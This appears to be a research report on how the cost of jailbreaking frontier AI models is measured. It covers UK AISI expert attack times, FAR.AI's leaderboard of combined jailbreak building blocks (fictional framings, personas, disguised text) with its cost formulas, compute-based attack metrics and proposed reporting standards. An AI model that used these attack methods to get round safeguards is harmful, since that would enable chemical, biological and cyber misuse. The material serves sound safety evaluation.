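The experts broke the first model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public attack, so the 40-fold ratio partly reflects the difference between using a known attack and inventing one. For a company worried about unskilled attackers, the need to invent an attack may matter more than the number of hours.

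Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the UK AISI team, gives two further comparisons.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harm | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

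UK AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much work companies put into their defenses. More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". Each figure comes from one team's search, and that team may have been lucky. If discoveries come at a constant average rate, a single search that succeeds after 7 hours is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours. Davies also says his team has developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenses improved, so a safeguard can improve a lot while the attack time stays the same.

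UK AISI's 2026 results mostly concern cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that UK AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including in multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying the final version. UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security blog Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the attacks it learned about, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

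Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes it took in 2025 to break one model's safeguards against harms other than biological misuse. The difference may reflect real progress in cybersecurity safeguards, but the models and requests were also different.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Expert time is scarce, and another team can't easily repeat a search that depends on one person's ideas. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, automated the search so that they could run the same attacks against every model.

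The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 contain the harmful request, for example within a fictional framing, and 21 add something to it, such as a persona. Another 17 disguise the text or turn it into an image, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The building blocks can be combined in over 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

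The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each domain. Half were technical questions that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and half were openly malicious. Each combination went through up to three stages:

1. Try it on 8 requests per domain, and continue in the domains where it works on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 new requests per domain, with the same threshold.
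3. Try it on all 72 requests, and call it universal for that domain if it works on at least 75%.

The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
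| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The dollar figures are for the random search only, so an attacker as experienced as the expert would probably pay much less in fees.

Even Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no universal jailbreak for biological threats, which fits UK AISI's finding that companies protect this domain best. But the grading may have contributed to this result. An answer counted as a success only if three automatic graders agreed that it complied, was relevant and contained at least half of the expected harmful details. On 600 human-labelled answers, the graders counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

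If such misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology the graders missed 33%, so a perfect jailbreak would score 67% and fail. The misses are probably less common for the strongest jailbreaks, and the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the 75% threshold is stricter in practice than it appears.

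### How the cost calculation works

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But a real attacker can stop after finding one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who tries combinations in random order, tests each on 8 requests, and runs a longer test only on those that work at least half the time. The longer test takes 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with conventional error rates. The expected cost is

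cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × r

Here c is the average price of one query, s is the share of combinations that pass the short test, and n is the number of combinations. W is the sum of each combination's chance of passing both tests, so it is roughly the number of reliable jailbreaks in the pool. The factor r, which is at least 1, raises the cost if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other.

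Suppose a query costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the short test, and the pool of 1,000 contains 20 reliable jailbreaks. The attacker then uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination, which cost about 88 cents. They need to try about 1,000/20 = 50 combinations, for a total of around $44. If the 20 jailbreaks are so similar that r is 2, the estimate doubles to about $88.

That last correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from this pool finds one of the 20 just as quickly whether or not they resemble one another. Similarity matters more to the defender, who may be able to stop all 20 with one fix.

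By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini under both methods, but the methods differ on which domain is cheapest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives cybersecurity as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, while in the second calculation cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed.

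The estimated cost also depends on the attacker's strategy. If the attacker skips the short test, the typical cost for Gemini rises from $393 to about $3,300. Oddly, the formula gives a lower cost when a jailbreak must work on a larger share of requests, because the longer test then needs fewer queries. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

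### The lower bound when no attack works

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W is effectively zero, and the formula would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead use a statistical rule for events that nobody has observed. If each combination has a chance p of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If each try has a probability p of success, the chance that n tries all fail drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%, and that an attacker needs more than 333 tries on average. Replacing W with 3 in the cost formula gives the corresponding minimum cost.

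The result is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker may spend less. If p were exactly 0.3%, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within the first 333 tries. The bound also grows with the size of the test, so another 1,000 failed attempts would double it even if the model stayed the same.

The published figure of $14,200 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, although the models' prices differ. It is also the same for attackers who skip the short test, even though the formula would make their minimum cost about 13 times as high.

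The same reasoning applies to human testers. SC Media reports that a public bounty program for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards received about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours of work and produced no universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a constant rate, people like these participants would need more than about 330 hours on average to find one. We can't infer from this how long UK AISI's experts would need.

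### Leaving out attacks that adapt

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks in which the attacker revises each attempt after seeing the model's response. They acknowledge that such attacks work particularly well against the best-defended models, but repeating the search for so many requests would have cost too much. They fixed all their combinations in advance, so the leaderboard is a static evaluation, though a much larger one than most.

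This changes little for Grok and Gemini, which fixed attacks already broke cheaply, but it could change the conclusion for the other two models. The leaderboard team also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, yet UK AISI developed one for cybersecurity in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, about a fifth of the supposed $14,000 minimum. The two teams may have tested different versions of the safeguards, and the $3,000 leaves out the years UK AISI spent building its skills and tools. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat "above $14,000" as the price of breaking a model by any method.

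*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. These were successes on individual requests, so they do not show that either model had a universal jailbreak.

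Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to the notes for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. That is much longer than UK AISI's six hours, so who the attacker is may matter as much as which model they attack.

Most evidence on newer models measures something other than cost. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like a real improvement, but the refusal rates don't show how much more it costs to break the newer model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of the leaderboard's combinations despite refusing only 59% of requests in OpenAI's tests, perhaps because the leaderboard tested the whole system, including the classifiers around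 the model.

### Computing as a common unit

The hours an attack takes depend on who carries it out, and its cost in dollars depends on a company's prices. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting the arithmetic operations the attack uses instead. Running a model once takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. They add up the operations for the attacked model, the judge and any model that writes the attacks. Their main measure is the average amount of computation at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests.

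The table gives some of their results on HarmBench, in trillions of operations. The attacks are GCG, which searches for a suffix, PAIR, which rewords the prompt, and a set of ready-made templates. Each attack ran for up to ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before fine-tuning | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after the first stage of fine-tuning | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
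| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The final version of Tulu 3 was cheaper to break than an earlier stage of the same model, which a developer testing only the final version would have missed. Extra safety training made Qwen3 more expensive to break with PAIR and slightly more expensive with templates, but it made GCG more effective. A single cost for breaking the model would hide these differences between attacks, so each cost needs to be reported with the attack used.

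Counting operations can also make larger models look more robust than they are. Breaking a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GCG took 20 times as much computing as breaking a 0.5-billion-parameter one. But each step takes about 14 times as much computing on the larger model, so most of the increase comes from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance to the attack.

In absolute terms, all these attacks took little compute. A GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or at most three minutes per request. The models attacked were small and open, so these figures are a poor guide to how hard it would be to break a commercial system with several layers of safeguards.

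### Whether a high cost amounts to security

Any cost estimate depends on the attacker's tools. FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the cost of building one. Breaking the safeguard would cost more for someone without the toolkit and less for someone with a better one. The cost of breaking a safeguard can therefore fall when somebody publishes a better tool, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

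Automation is likely to lower the cost of breaking a safeguard. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Coding agents have also devised attacks on language models that outperform published attacks. Defenders can automate too. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A company can fix the jailbreaks it finds before attackers get access to the model, but it has to find nearly all of them.

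The cost may also be a one-time expense. A universal jailbreak is reusable, so if one group spends $14,000 to find it and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14 per person. The cost of discovery is then a poor measure of what most attackers pay. An attack can also transfer between models. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on one open model and used them on another, 15% of requests still succeeded.

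On a stricter view, which fits how Nasr and colleagues test defenses, a safeguard that an attacker can break with a day of computing isn't secure at all. The comparison with cryptography supports this view, since engineers choose a cipher's key length so that no realistic attacker could try all the keys, whereas a criminal group can afford several days of an expert's time. The stricter view seems right about what "secure" should mean, but an insecure safeguard may still prevent some harm.

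A safeguard that takes many requests to break can give the company time to notice the attack. An attacker who searches at random has to send thousands of blatantly dangerous requests, and a company that monitors its users can suspend the attacker's accounts. The leaderboard's formula doesn't include the cost of lost accounts, so a real search might cost more. Gleave considers account bans weak for now because resellers make it easy to get a new account, and suggests requiring a minimum deposit.

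Delay also gives companies time to fix jailbreaks before they spread. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, it also checked that attacks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked. Fixing jailbreaks limits how long a shared one stays useful, which weakens the objection that attackers only have to do the work once. It doesn't help against jailbreaks that their discoverers keep secret.

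The skill an attack requires matters separately from the time it takes. UK AISI's experts developed one attack in 7 hours, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. As long as nobody publishes such an attack, the safeguard stops most people.

UK AISI makes a broader case for delaying attackers, arguing that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but attackers can't yet use it cheaply. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

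How long the buffer lasts depends on the least protected model with the same capability. If Claude Fable 5 refuses an attacker, the attacker can try Grok 4.5. FAR.AI has also tested every leading open-weight model, and Gleave says it has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Making one model harder to break therefore helps most while that model can do something dangerous that the others can't.

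### Proposals for common reporting

Attackers can switch models, so it would help to know how the safeguards on different models compare. But companies have mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with its predecessor. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, but it does not cover safeguards.

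FAR.AI proposes its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a shared minimum. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get dangerous help from the model. Timm and colleagues emphasize that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. Failing is more informative than passing, because other companies already use defenses that stop these attacks. Governments could make the standard a condition for buying a model, but a company could prepare for the standard's 67 attack building blocks without becoming much more robust to others. FAR.AI plans to update the list for this reason.

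Academic proposals focus on stating the attacker's budget explicitly. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that two studies can use the same requests and the same judge but allow very different numbers of attempts, and proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target. The budget can also change which attack looks best. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), some long-conversation attacks lost much of their success when allowed fewer restarts, while others hardly changed.

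*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the attack success rate to get a cost per successful jailbreak:

cost per success = average effort per request / attack success rate

Suppose an attacker spends 40 queries per request and succeeds on 20% of requests. Each success takes 200 queries on average. If a success takes 5 queries on the undefended model, the safeguard makes the attacker use 40 times as many queries. This ratio measures how much protection the safeguard adds, but only against this attack.

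The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, made a wider set of proposals in June 2026. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk and the share of harmless requests their safeguards block. It also recommends reporting how easily testers got past the safeguards and how capable the model remained afterwards. A company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so GovAI wants separate results for each major version of the service. It also wants companies to say in advance how they will tighten safeguards as models become more useful for biology.

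Anthropic has drafted a scale for individual cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Two of its four criteria measure how hard the jailbreak is to find and how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for ease of discovery. The other two criteria measure how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with and how much it adds to what attackers can do with the tools they already have.

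That last criterion can override the rest. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score 0, however easy or hard it was to find.
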